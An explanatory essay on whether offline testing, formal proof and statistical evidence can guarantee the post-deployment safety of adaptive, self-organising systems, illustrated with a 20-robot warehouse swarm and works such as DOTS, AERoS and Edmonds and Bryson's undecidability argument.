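# Whether offline testing can guarantee the safety of adaptive, self-organising systems after deployment

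## What offline testing, adaptation and self-organisation are, and what a guarantee would have to say

Offline testing means testing a system in a laboratory, a simulator or a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of its working environment), before its real use or apart from it. The brake pad or payroll program that customers get is nearly the same as the one tested. It is harder to apply test results to the later use of an adaptive system, which changes its own behaviour in response to what it meets, or a self-organising system, whose overall order arises from interactions among its parts without central control. Robot swarms, self-adjusting software, learning controllers and groups of AI agents have one or both of these properties. Designers mostly develop them by trial and error offline, then release them into situations that nobody can list in full. Engineers and computer scientists disagree about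 whether evidence from before release can guarantee safety afterwards, partly because they mean different things by a guarantee.

### A warehouse swarm

The recurring example is a warehouse in which 20 small robots fetch goods. *DOTS* (Jones, Milner and colleagues, 2022) describes a real testbed of 20 such robots, each 250 mm across, weighing 3 kg and costing about £1,000, with a top speed of 2 m/s and a platform that lifts 2 kg. Large warehouse operators such as Amazon and Ocado often use a central planner to direct their robots, but a DOTS robot acts on what its own cameras and distance sensors detect and on what nearby robots broadcast. Users develop its control software in simulation and then load it onto the physical machines. *Enabling Urgency-aware Robot Swarm Intralogistics using Smart IoT Tags* (2026) describes DOTS robots in a warehouse task where an operator can change an item's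 priority while the swarm is working.

The rules for one robot can be very simple. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) describes a simulation modelled on these machines, in which each robot wanders at random through a 10 m by 10 m space, avoids collisions and compares the number of any item in range with the number a user has requested. No robot has a map. A robot in the delivery area picks up a signal and afterwards broadcasts to its neighbours how recently it visited. One test lasts 500 seconds, and the score is the number of correct deliveries.

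Suppose the designers of the warehouse swarm found their rules by trial and error in a simulator of this kind. They changed a rule, ran the simulated swarm, and kept the change if more goods arrived and fewer robots collided. In one version of the example, the rules stay fixed after installation. In another, each robot keeps adjusting the distance at which it gives way to others, based on how quickly its recent trips went.

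*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) offers a model for specifying the harm to avoid. It sets safety requirements for a swarm of robots that stores and fetches coats at public events. One requirement is that the swarm should have fewer than one collision above 0.5 m/s in a day of faultless operation. Another is that no more than 10 per cent of the robots should be standing still outside the delivery site. A jam that blocks a critical path is a hazard of the swarm as a whole, and it can happen even when every robot in it is working correctly. The paper points out that the existing ISO standards for service and industrial robots cover single robots and leave out such hazards.

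In the warehouse, a harmful failure is a collision above 0.5 m/s, and the failure rate is the probability that a 500-second run contains at least one. An eight-hour day contains about 58 such runs, so a failure rate of one in a thousand per run means a 5 to 6 per cent chance of at least one harmful collision per day, if the runs are independent. The rate also depends on the operating conditions, which are the range of situations the safety claim covers. Abeywickrama and colleagues' list includes a dry floor, a slope of at most 20 degrees and no more than four boxes and robots per square metre. The same robots can have different failure rates in two warehouses that both satisfy the list, because one is crowded far more often.

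### Adaptive, self-organising, emergent

Many writers treat self-organisation and emergence as the same thing, and Fromm (2006), in *On Engineering and Emergence*, uses the words interchangeably. *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) separates them, defining self-organising systems as those that "acquire and maintain structure themselves, without external control". Such systems may take in data from outside but not instructions, so whether a system counts as self-organising depends on where one draws its boundary. For example, a computer is self-organising if it configures its own drivers when someone plugs in a device, but not if the user has to install them.

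A system shows emergence when the interactions of its parts produce behaviour of the whole that no part represents. The warehouse robots might settle into lanes of traffic between the shelves and the delivery area although no rule specifies lanes. De Wolf and Holvoet give examples of self-organisation without emergence and of emergence without self-organisation. A team in which every member carries a model of the intended overall behaviour can organise itself, but that behaviour is not emergent because the members already represent it. The volume of a gas emerges from the attraction and repulsion of its particles, but a gas in a steady state is not self-organising because it gains no order over time.

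Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, found that there is still no consensus on a formal definition of either "emergence" or "swarm". They distinguish nominal emergence, where it is plain how the parts produce the whole, as in a clock, from weak emergence, where the whole clearly depends on the parts but it is hard to see how, as in a flock of starlings. Strong emergence, where the whole is irreducible to the parts, is a matter for philosophers of mind. The warehouse swarm is weakly emergent. Its lanes and jams follow from the rules and the surroundings, so a simulator can reveal them, though a designer may be unable to predict them by reading the rules.

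De Wolf and Holvoet include adaptability in self-organisation itself, meaning that the system keeps its order when circumstances change. Assessing safety requires a narrower sense, in which a system is adaptive only if what it encounters in use changes how it responds later. A swarm with fixed rules that routes its traffic around a fallen box is adaptive in the first sense but not the second, because each robot still responds to a given sensor reading as it did during testing. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual construction in software, in which one component does the work under a fixed program and a controller replaces that program when conditions change.

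On this usage, a system can have either property without the other. Gershenson (2007), in *Design and Control of Self-organizing Systems*, uses the thermostat as an example of a simple control device, which keeps the temperature within a zone set by the user. An ordinary thermostat always follows the same rule, whereas a learning thermostat, which revises its heating times as it records a household's habits, is adaptive but not self-organising. The 20 robots with fixed rules are self-organising but not adaptive, and the robots that keep adjusting their give-way distance are both.

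### Why designers work by trial and error

A designer of the warehouse swarm wants the robots collectively to deliver goods without hurting anyone, but has to write rules for individual robots. Birattari, Ligot and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, hold that in the general case it is impossible to tell what the individual robots should do to produce a desired collective behaviour, because nobody can specify their interactions at design time. For example, a rule to keep 30 cm from the nearest neighbour is harmless for one robot in an open hall but may bring 20 robots in a narrow aisle to a standstill.

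Designers typically "proceed by trial and error", guided by intuition and experience, according to *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca and Birattari, 2016). Offline design makes this process more systematic, often with an optimisation program in the designer's place. The program proposes sets of rules, tests each in simulation, and keeps the ones that score better. When the search ends, designers load the best rules onto the robots unchanged. In the studies the paper reviews, each candidate received between 3 and 100 simulated trials, most commonly ten. One group made the controller so simple that only 194,481 versions were possible, tried them all in simulation, and then ran the best one 30 times on 40 real robots. Ten trials may be enough to tell a good candidate from a poor one, but they would almost certainly miss a collision that happens once in a thousand runs.

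Online design moves the search into the working environment, where the robots try out rules as they work. Francesca and Birattari see an advantage in this because the search can use information about the real site and follow changes there. However, the search is limited to the robots' own computing power and to scores that each robot can calculate locally, and someone must remove dangerous candidates beforehand. A swarm designed online is adaptive in the narrow sense, so a test before release covers its starting rules and search method, not the rules it will have a month later.

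Edmonds and Bryson (2004), in *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, gave a mathematical reason to doubt that any fully general method could replace the guessing. If a specification language can express basic arithmetic, then no program can take every specification that has a solution and return software that meets it. Nor can any program check, for every pairing of specification and software, whether the two match. Either program would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary computation ever stops, and Turing proved that no program can do this. They added that even agents that only pass tokens to each other and test whether a store is empty have the full power of a computer. The result concerns all programs at once, so it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular swarm. Birattari and colleagues cite methods that support the designer for specific classes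 of mission under restrictive assumptions, but practitioners lack a method that works beyond such cases. *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that researchers have validated many control algorithms for large groups by simulation or experiment but have not yet studied their stability mathematically.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

A guarantee, in the broad sense, is a claim about safety in use, and people give the word to claims of quite different kinds.

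One kind of guarantee is a proof from stated assumptions. Cheng and colleagues call this pattern "assume/guarantee", meaning that if certain conditions hold, the system has certain properties. In the warehouse, for example, a robot moving at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops within v²/2a. The DOTS robot stops within 0.5 m from its top speed of 2 m/s if it can brake as hard as its maximum acceleration of 4 m/s². Its camera images take about 0.08 seconds to reach the computer's memory, during which the robot travels another 0.16 m. If it brakes the moment the image arrives, it will therefore stop short of any stationary object that it sees from more than 0.66 m away. This conclusion is certain given the assumptions, but it is no longer guaranteed if a wet floor or a dirty lens makes one of them false.

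Proofs about the whole swarm follow the same pattern with a more elaborate model. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) cites work in which researchers described a swarm's overall behaviour with a probabilistic model and examined it using the model checker PRISM, a program that computes whether a model has a stated property. It also notes that earlier approaches of this type did not use simulation data to make the formal model accurate, so how well the model matched the swarm was one more assumption.

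A statistical bound is another kind of guarantee, based on counting failures in tests. After a series of tests, an engineer may claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000 runs. This means that if many teams tested and calculated in the same way, at least 95 in 100 would get a limit above the true rate. Even a series with no failures gives a limit, which depends on the number of runs. The limit applies to the population of runs the engineer sampled, so simulated runs support a claim about the simulated swarm.

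Regulators and safety engineers often ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Abeywickrama and colleagues build theirs for the cloakroom swarm in six stages, from the scope of the claim to deployment, using a diagram notation that links each claim to its evidence. A safety case can include expert judgement as well as proofs and statistical bounds. For example, a safety engineering expert reviewed their safety requirements, and all but one were tested in a simulation of a 4 m by 4 m laboratory. The swarm, however, is meant for events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The main merit of the format is that readers can see this step from laboratory to venue and ask what evidence supports it, though deciding whether that evidence is good enough still takes judgement.

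### Three gaps between the test and later use

A single inequality shows what a claim about the warehouse has to cover. It is bookkeeping, a direct use of the triangle inequality, and no finding of the swarm literature. Let r̂ be the failure rate that the designers measured in their simulated tests, and r_sim the true rate in the simulator, which they would obtain from endless runs. Let r_0 be the real rate in the warehouse on the day of release and r_t the real rate at some later time t. Then

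r_t ≤ r̂ + |r_sim − r̂| + |r_0 − r_sim| + |r_t − r_0|.

The reason is that r_t equals r̂ plus the three differences taken with their signs, and no difference is larger than its absolute value.

The term |r_sim − r̂| is the gap from too few tests, because the designers may have been lucky in their runs. The gap from an imperfect simulator is |r_0 − r_sim|. Roboticists use "reality gap" for both the difference between a simulator and the real world and the loss of performance it causes, and "transfer" for the degree to which what they observed offline also holds in real use. Kegeleirs and Garzón Ramos (2023), in *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, measured transfer between robot platforms by the drop in performance after a move from one to another. The search for good rules can widen the reality gap, because it may favour rules that exploit peculiarities of the design model, the simulation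 used for the search. The gap from change after release is |r_t − r_0|. Wheels wear and managers move shelves, so even the swarm with fixed rules has this gap. In the swarm whose robots keep adjusting their give-way distance, the rules change too.

An example with invented figures shows how much each term contributes. Suppose the designers saw 4 failures in 2,000 simulated runs, so that r̂ is 0.002, and can justify limits of 0.002 for the gap from too few tests, 0.010 for the simulator and 0.020 for later change. The later failure rate is then at most 0.034. Ten times as many simulated runs would reduce the first limit to roughly 0.0006, but the total only to about 0.033. The sum can overstate the failure rate because it uses the absolute value of each gap. If the simulator exaggerates collisions, the real rate is lower than the simulated one, but the sum still adds the difference. The sum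 also gives no guarantee until someone supplies the limits. Any limit based on statistics holds only at its stated confidence, and so does the total.

The three main positions on offline evidence differ over which of these gaps can be closed before release. Defenders of proof before release hold that a proof can close all three. It covers every run of the model, and if its assumptions are true of the warehouse and of every change the robots may make to their rules, its conclusion also holds outside the simulator and after release. Defenders of experiment, who share Edmonds and Bryson's doubts about formal methods, expect those assumptions to fail in any complex system. They would narrow the gap from too few tests by running more of them and the simulator gap by trials on real robots, and they accept that tests cover change after release only as far as the testers anticipated it. Cheng and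 colleagues, and others who want assurance to continue in operation, hold that this last gap depends on events that have not yet happened, so some of the checking has to take place while the system runs. One way to do this is with a runtime monitor, a component that watches the robots and triggers a safe response when they are about to break a limit.

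## The view that safety can be proved before release

A test shows what a system did on one occasion, whereas a proof covers everything that a model of the system can do. The designers of the warehouse swarm could watch two million simulated runs without seeing every way 20 robots can meet between the shelves. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes the full coverage of a proof as an obvious benefit of formal methods for swarms, since a simulation or field trial shows only one instance of the swarm's behaviour. Coverage matters most for failures too rare to turn up in tests, because a proof that the model allows no collisions rules out even a collision that would happen once in ten million runs.

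Proof is also attractive for systems that adapt, because a proof that assumes only that the robots' rules stay within certain limits holds for every rule they might learn within those limits. Nobody has to predict which one they will learn.

### Checking every state of a model

Model checking provides such coverage automatically. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with the permitted steps between them, and writes the safety requirement in a logic that can express "always" and "eventually". A program then explores every state the model can reach. If the requirement fails, the program returns a counterexample, a step-by-step path to the failure.

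Two robots in a narrow aisle of four cells move at the same moments and follow the rule "enter the next cell if it is empty". They can occupy different cells in only 12 ways, so every arrangement can be checked quickly. Checking them shows that robots facing each other from cells 1 and 3 both detect that cell 2 is empty, and both drive into it. Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, recalls a more serious case, in which a model checker found an error in a control system meant to protect buildings in earthquakes. The error would have made the shaking worse.

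Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each step and calculates how likely the model is to break the requirement. The calculation covers the whole model rather than a sample of its runs.

Swarms are hard to check because the number of possible states multiplies with each added robot. If each robot can be in one of six states, such as searching, picking up or avoiding an obstacle, then 20 robots have 6²⁰ joint states, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Engineers can shrink the model by recording only how many robots are in each state, which leaves 53,130 combinations. A model that stays closer to the robots' actual programs soon becomes too large to check. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments with detailed probabilistic models in which checking was feasible for fewer than four robots. Engineers also cannot simply verify one robot and apply the result to the whole team.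 *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) points out that a team may behave differently from its members, and that it is unclear how best to link proofs about individual robots to proofs about the team.

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* used the counting method on five DOTS robots that fetch items in a cloakroom 3.7 m square. One requirement was that no robot should ever enter an 85 cm by 185 cm zone in front of the fire exit. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and 10 in a detailed one, used the results to fill in their formal models, and checked about 55 properties with PRISM. The model checker found a path on which a robot was in the forbidden zone at the 11th time step, so the swarm, as modelled, broke its safety rule. The researchers proposed a radio beacon at the fire door that the robots would avoid. Finding no violation would have been weaker evidence, because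 the researchers averaged the trials before building the models, which could therefore miss an event that no trial produced or that averaging hid.

Other verifications give designers a limit within which a system meets its specification. The 2018 survey describes how Kouvaros and Lomuscio added faults to a model of a robot swarm that follows a simple navigation algorithm. They calculated the ratio of faulty to working robots at which the swarm stops meeting its specification.

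### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that holds when the system starts and that no permitted step can break. To prove one, an engineer shows that the starting state satisfies the condition and that every permitted step, including every permitted adaptation, preserves it. By induction, the system never leaves the set of safe states that satisfy the condition, however long it runs.

For example, a DOTS robot moving through the warehouse at top speed needs up to 0.66 m to stop for an obstacle, so two robots approaching each other head-on need 1.32 m. Suppose the software accepts a learned give-way distance only if it is between 1.4 m and 3 m. If the cameras and brakes work as assumed, no learned value can lead to a head-on collision, and the proof does not depend on how the robots learn. However, with four boxes and robots per square metre, neighbours are about half a metre apart. Robots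 following this rule would hardly move, and the swarm would break the requirement that no more than 10 per cent of them stand still. The designer would have to let the permitted distance shrink as a robot slows down and prove a more complicated invariant.

In *Formal Modeling and Verification of Systems with Self-x Properties*, Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif (2006) verified a small factory cell that reorganises itself. Each of its three robots has three tools, to drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it, and carts carry workpieces between the robots. When a drill breaks, the cell gives the drilling to another robot and reroutes the carts. They used a model checker to prove that every workpiece eventually receives all three treatments as long as some working arrangement is still possible, and that the robots never apply them in the wrong order.

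For these proofs, the researchers assumed that the reorganisation always assigns all three tasks and gives the carts different routes. They also assumed that, if a working arrangement exists, it never leaves a robot with a task whose tool is broken. They didn't model an algorithm that does this, so they proved only that the cell works correctly if its reorganisation meets these assumptions.

*Constraining Self-organisation Through Corridors of Correct Behaviour* (Nafz, Seebach and colleagues, 2011) offers a way to ensure that assumption holds. A short program, the result checker, sits between the adaptation method and the machines. It compares each proposed arrangement with the invariant and blocks any that would violate it. Engineers then have to prove only that the machines behave correctly under arrangements that satisfy the invariant, and that the checker recognises such arrangements.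 They can do both before release. The adaptation method can be a neural network or a genetic algorithm that nobody has verified, because the checker stops its mistakes from reaching the machines.

The checker can reject a bad arrangement but can't supply a good one, and Nafz and colleagues' specification allows for the system finding no solution. The system may also violate their invariant when a part fails, then restore it. This is acceptable for a production line that stands idle while it reorganises, but an invariant that guards against a harm such as a collision has to hold without interruption, because no later adaptation can undo the harm.

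### Freezing or bounding what adapts

A simpler way to keep a proof valid is to freeze learning at release, as in offline design, so that the program that runs is the one designers tested or verified. This reduces the gap caused by changes after release but does not remove it, because the machines and the warehouse still change.

Bounding is less drastic, because the system may still learn in ways that preserve the proof, but in no others. Gordon studied agents whose plans are finite-state automata, which are diagrams of states joined by permitted transitions. Her example is a planetary lander with two rovers that pass samples to each other. Engineers verify the joint plan before the mission, and the agents may revise it afterwards. Gordon proved that certain kinds of revision always preserve certain classes of property, so engineers need not verify the plan again after such revisions.

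If a revision only removes options from a plan, a proof that something never happens still holds, because every remaining sequence of actions was already in the verified plan. If the revision adds an option, the proof may no longer hold. For revisions that might break a property, Gordon developed faster ways to repeat the check while the agents are working, one of which ran up to half a billion times faster than standard verification. However, the computation needed to check a property of the whole group still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

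Designers can also restrict the system from the outset. *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1998) advises builders of multi-agent software to use few agents, noting that more than 10 is often considered many. It also recommends few communication channels, simple exchanges such as a request and a reply, and as few AI techniques as possible at the start. If 20 warehouse robots can all communicate directly with each other, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 channels, although 19 would be enough to connect them all.

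The advice came from a decade of building such systems, not from controlled comparisons, and following it does not guarantee that a system can be proved safe. Wooldridge and Jennings conceded that often the only way to find out what a group of agents will do is to run it repeatedly. They argued that a small, simple system is easier to predict, and the same features make it easier to verify.

All these restrictions limit what a system can do. Edmonds and Bryson object that agents able to cope with unforeseen circumstances can generally also behave in unforeseen ways, so designers who make agents provably predictable may remove the adaptability that the job requires. They add that limits on the number of agents and on communication exclude the open, changing environments where people most want to use such systems. Whether this is a good reason to avoid restrictions depends on the job. A warehouse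 that needs 20 robots can't manage with three, but it may lose little if no robot can learn a give-way distance below the safe minimum.

### Edmonds and Bryson's undecidability argument

Edmonds and Bryson object on mathematical grounds to fully general methods for writing software to meet a specification (the "programming problem") and for deciding whether given software meets one (the "checking problem"). They show how a general method for either problem would solve the halting problem.

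The argument uses finite tables. All programs and all inputs are numbered. For any n, a table with n rows and n columns can record which of the first n programs stop on which of the first n inputs, with a 1 for each pair that stops and a 0 for each that runs for ever. Because the table is finite, some program contains it as a stored list, even if nobody knows which entries are right. A specification of the correct table also exists, because Gödel's work shows that any language able to express basic arithmetic can express the statement that program x stops on input y.

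Now suppose someone had a general method for the programming problem. To find out whether program 7 stops on input 12, they would write the specification for n = 12, use the method to produce the program with the correct table, and look up the entry for 7 and 12. They could do the same for any program and input, which would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, there is no such method.

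A general method for the checking problem would lead to the same contradiction. There are 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) ways to fill a 12 by 12 table with zeros and ones, and one of these tables is correct. Because the number is finite, the user could try the tables one at a time until the checking method accepted one, and then look up the entry.

Edmonds and Bryson's token-passing agents form a GASP system, short for "Giving Agent System with Plans". Each agent has a store of tokens, which grows by one at every time step, and a fixed list of plans. A plan can make the agent give tokens to others, and it ends with a test of whether a certain agent's store is empty, which determines the next plan. Edmonds and Bryson showed how to imitate a register machine, a standard model of a computer with numbered memory cells, with one agent for each cell and two spare agents. With suitable plans, these agents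 can therefore compute anything a Turing machine can.

They then applied Rice's theorem, according to which no program can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property. They extended the theorem to any division of GASP systems into two groups, which is too broad, because the theorem covers only what a system computes, not how it is built. For example, one can decide whether a GASP system has exactly three agents by counting them. However, many questions about behaviour, such as whether an agent will ever reach a certain plan, cannot be decided by any general procedure.

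### How far the argument reaches

The result rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but a designer needs a proof about only one. A program that counts down from ten and then ends will obviously stop, although no method can determine for every program whether it stops. A verification tool can also return "unknown", and the designer can then simplify the system until the tool succeeds. Such a tool rejects some safe systems, but every system it accepts satisfies the specification. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It argues that no fixed formal system can certify all valid behaviours once their complexity, measured by the length of the shortest description, passes a threshold. An individual decision can still come with its own proof, which a program can check efficiently.

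The proof about the checking problem also depends on an unusual kind of specification. The programs in it are stored tables, which are about as simple as programs can be, but they are difficult to check because the specification depends on which other programs stop. A requirement that no collision above 0.5 m/s occurs within 500 seconds does not depend on this.

The GASP argument depends on stores that can grow without limit, but real robots have finite memories. A deterministic machine with N possible states must, within N steps, either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. So in principle an engineer can settle any question about its behaviour by examining finitely many states. The practical obstacle is the number of states, which is about 10²⁴⁶⁶ for one kilobyte of memory. Gordon cites a system with 10¹²⁰ states, checked in 1994, as one of the largest checked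 up to then, and about 50 bytes of memory can have that many states. Engineers used regularities in that system to avoid checking each state individually, but few adaptive systems are so regular.

Finally, the undecidability argument gives testing no advantage over proof. If no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program ever fails, running tests can't decide it either. A test can reveal a failure, but a program that has run safely for a million steps may fail on the next. Edmonds and Bryson's case for experiment therefore needs support other than undecidability.

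### The model and the specification may be wrong

Edmonds and Bryson also raise a stronger objection, that a proof connects a specification to a model, and either may misdescribe the world. They add that engineers must choose between a specification that states the abstract goal and one they can check. The warehouse owner wants a robot to "deliver the goods without hurting anyone", but nobody can check a program against that. Engineers can check "no collision above 0.5 m/s", but then someone has to show that meeting this requirement keeps people safe, and a robot could meet it while gently pushing a ladder from under a worker.

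Using a system can also make its specification out of date. Edmonds and Bryson give the example of fraud-detection software, which leads criminals to attempt other kinds of fraud. In the warehouse, workers who learn that the robots always stop may begin to step in front of them at distances no one considered when writing the proof.

The cloakroom swarm shows how a model can differ from the machines it represents. In 200-second trials with real robots, a robot was in the forbidden zone for an average of 73 seconds, compared with 46 in the detailed simulation. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 44 seconds, compared with 11 in the simulation. With only five real trials and ten simulated ones, some of the difference may be chance, though the researchers also expected small inaccuracies in the simulation to add up over a trial. The swarm broke the rule in both the models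 and the real trials, but to different extents, and a guarantee that a failure rate lies below a certain limit depends on predicting that extent correctly.

A proof therefore closes the gaps left by the simulator and by later change only if its assumptions are true, and engineers must check most of those by measurement. Proof is still useful because it shows which measurements matter, and measuring how hard a robot brakes on a wet floor is much easier than waiting for a rare combination of 20 robots to occur.

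### Recent work on learning systems

In current proposals for proving the safety of AI systems, the proof explicitly depends on a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model need not be complete, but where feasible it should err on the side of caution by including more futures than can actually occur.

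The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, supports work of this kind. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the aim is to produce certificates, which anyone can check efficiently, showing that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million and says the programme is needed because AI agents now write software faster than people can verify it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* sets out plans for open-source tools that groups of AI agents would use to produce formally verified work.

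The world model is the hardest component to supply. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws among the possible foundations but notes that they are still hard to construct. It also proposes turning parts of what a system has learned into verified code, and illustrates the limits of this with a physicist who can program a method for steering a rocket but not the way she recognises her mother. Similarly, a warehouse robot's braking rule would be easier to convert into verified code than its ability to tell a person from a stack of boxes.

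Results so far concern limited tasks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites the verification of an emergency braking system controlled by a neural network. The method, reachability analysis, calculates a region that contains every position and speed the vehicle could reach from a range of starting conditions. If this region includes no collision, the controller is safe for all those starting conditions, provided the equations for the vehicle are accurate. The paper adds that a verified property of one component helps to assure the whole system only when engineers also justify the assumptions behind the verification and the component's connections to the rest of the system.

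*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proof with testing because, the researchers write, full verification of learning systems in complex physical environments has long been intractable. Their tool divides a system into parts and lets engineers support the claim about each part by different means. In case studies of automatic braking and drone safety, they assumed that the sensor manufacturers' guarantees were correct and concentrated their tests on the conditions that remained uncertain. With the same amount of computing, this gave stronger probabilistic guarantees than testing each system as a whole. The result depends on the manufacturers' guarantees being correct, and because part of it rests on tests, the bound holds with a stated level of confidence rather than with certainty.

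Neither example involves a system that keeps learning after release. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that would learn a world model as they work and build a simpler, symbolic version of it for verification. It cites earlier research in which the error of such a simplification could be measured. The proposal is still a research programme, and it assumes that the agent's own model is accurate instead of assuming that the designers' model is. Highly accurate predictions would not be enough to justify that assumption. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), explains that mistakes in observation, memory or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the model updates itself.

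## The view that experiment before release is the best available evidence

Engineers have to support the assumptions of a proof with measurements. Bruce Edmonds, Joanna Bryson and Jochen Fromm, who wrote about multi-agent software in the early 2000s, argue that engineers should also test the behaviour of the whole system. Edmonds and Bryson hold that a system's intended behaviour "is only a hypothesis" about what it will do, and that in a complex system the designers' hypothesis is likely to be wrong. The designers of the warehouse swarm, for example, may reasonably expect that robots which give way to each other will not jam, but two robots giving way at opposite ends of an aisle might wait for each other for ever.

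Edmonds and Bryson argue from undecidability, which limits tests as much as proofs, and also, more practically, from three kinds of complexity. A system is syntactically complex if the only real way to learn what its rules produce is to run it. They cite pseudo-random number generators, whose output looks patternless although every step follows a fixed rule. A system is semantically complex if any formal description of it is incomplete, for instance because different people wrote the parts and nobody has all the code. A system is analytically complex if its parts behave differently when separated, as in the warehouse swarm, where no test of a lone robot can produce a traffic jam.

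Fromm argues that a distributed system can be so complex that it forms a small world with its own laws, which designers have to discover as natural scientists do, by observation, hypothesis, prediction and test. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. Its rules do not include gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, but people who know about gliders can use them as parts of a larger design. Fromm adds that experiment alone is not enough, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of elements, states and rules. Designers therefore work down from the required overall behaviour to candidate rules, test these in simulation, and repeat.

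He also expects such systems to be predictable only on some scales. Forecasters can predict tomorrow's weather well and the character of a season roughly, but do worse in between. Similarly, experiments might show how often the warehouse robots jam but not when the next jam will occur, and the frequency is enough to support a claim about a failure rate.

*Testing AGVs in Dynamic Warehouse Environments*, by Helleboogh, Holvoet and Berbers, applies the experimental approach to automated guided vehicles (AGVs), unmanned machines that carry loads. Because the vehicles operate without central control, they may come into conflict. The researchers embed the control software in a simulated warehouse to test how it handles these conflicts. Unlike most model checking, this test runs the control software itself, though the warehouse is still a model.

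### Annotated hypotheses

Edmonds and Bryson propose that programmers attach testable hypotheses to all code they intend for reuse. Anyone can check a hypothesis by running the code again and comparing the results with the prediction. Testers then add the parameter ranges they covered, the number of runs and the statistical significance of the results. The code should also be unlikely to produce the predicted result by chance.

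Their example is a genetic algorithm, a search program that imitates natural selection. Because it uses random steps, a proof of its performance is unlikely. An entry would state the probability that a population of a given size, with a mutation rate of 10 per cent, finds the single solution to a problem of a given size within a given number of generations.

A record for the warehouse swarm's give-way rule might look like this, with invented figures:

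| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Component | Give-way rule with a fixed distance, combined with random wandering |
| Hypothesis | Fewer than 1 in 100 runs of 500 seconds contain a collision above 0.5 m/s |
| Conditions | Simulated dry floor, 10 m by 10 m, speeds up to 2 m/s |
| Swarm sizes | 10, 15 and 20 robots |
| Number of runs | 2,000 at each size |
| Runs with a harmful collision | 1, 2 and 4 |
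| Significance | If the true rate were 1 in 100, the chance of 4 or fewer such runs in 2,000 would be about 1 in 60,000 |

The record needs a second hypothesis, about deliveries, because a swarm that never moved would also pass the collision test.

Judging only by these simulations, designers could reuse the rule in another warehouse with the same floor and 18 robots. Nobody tested 18 robots, but the swarms of 15 and 20 both passed by a wide margin.

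A third warehouse needs 30 robots. The number of harmful runs in the record rises roughly in line with the number of pairs of robots, which is 45, 105 and 190 for 10, 15 and 20 robots. Thirty robots form 435 pairs, so the trend predicts about 9 harmful runs in 2,000, well under 1 in 100. The designers cannot rely on this figure, because the record has no runs with more than 20 robots. With 30, the queue at the delivery area might block the aisles and make collisions much more frequent. Under Edmonds and Bryson's scheme, the designers can either avoid the rule or test it with 30 robots themselves. Edmonds and Bryson expect reliable components to emerge as many developers contribute tests, much as volunteers maintain the Linux operating system.

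The scheme suits software better than robots, because rerunning a sorting program tests the program people will use, while running a robot's program in a simulator leaves out the real wheels and floor. Analytic complexity is also a problem for the scheme. The give-way rule passed its tests with random wandering, but it may fail with a rule that sends every robot along the shortest route. The tested range therefore has to include the other components, and the number of tests multiplies with each component that developers might replace.

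### Working systems that nobody understands

In a chapter of *Engineering Self-Organising Systems* (Brueckner, Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues, 2005), Edmonds distinguishes two ways of obtaining a useful system. In the engineering approach, people do most of the work before the system exists, using methods that have worked in the past. In the adaptive approach, they repeatedly test and change an existing system until it is good enough, much as an owner trains a guard dog. Most projects combine the two, but Edmonds argues that self-organising software will need far more adaptation than programmers are used to.

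Edmonds demonstrated this with the token-passing agents from the undecidability argument. In one experiment he used a population of 24 systems, each with ten agents, and gave every agent five plans. A program ran each system for 500 time steps and scored it by its period, the time the pattern of tokens in the agents' stores took to repeat. The program then kept the best third unchanged, discarded the worst third, and completed the next generation with copies of the best two-thirds, in which each number in a plan had a 10 per cent chance of changing at random. After 366 generations, one system had a period of more than 500 steps. When Edmonds gave the agents ten plans each, a similar population passed 1,000 steps in only 24 generations.

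The search produced a working system but no explanation of how it worked. The winning system contains as many as 300 numbers, up to six in each plan, and nobody chose any of them for a reason. The program kept a number if the system as a whole scored well, whether or not that number contributed.

The score was also ambiguous, because a system received the top score if it had not completed a repetition by step 500. A system that ran for 450 steps before settling into a 60-step cycle would score as highly as one with a much longer cycle. A designer could hardly tell the two apart by reading their plans, but could by running them for longer. Edmonds concludes that people will have to study such systems as scientists study natural phenomena, through hypothesis and experiment. Fromm likewise notes that it is often hard to understand why the result of an evolutionary algorithm is good, or how it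 works.

This lack of understanding limits what designers can infer from tests. Designers who wrote the give-way rule know that it depends on braking distance, so they can predict trouble on a wet floor without testing on one. An evolved rule might depend on aisle width or the order in which goods arrive, and designers would discover this only by varying each factor.

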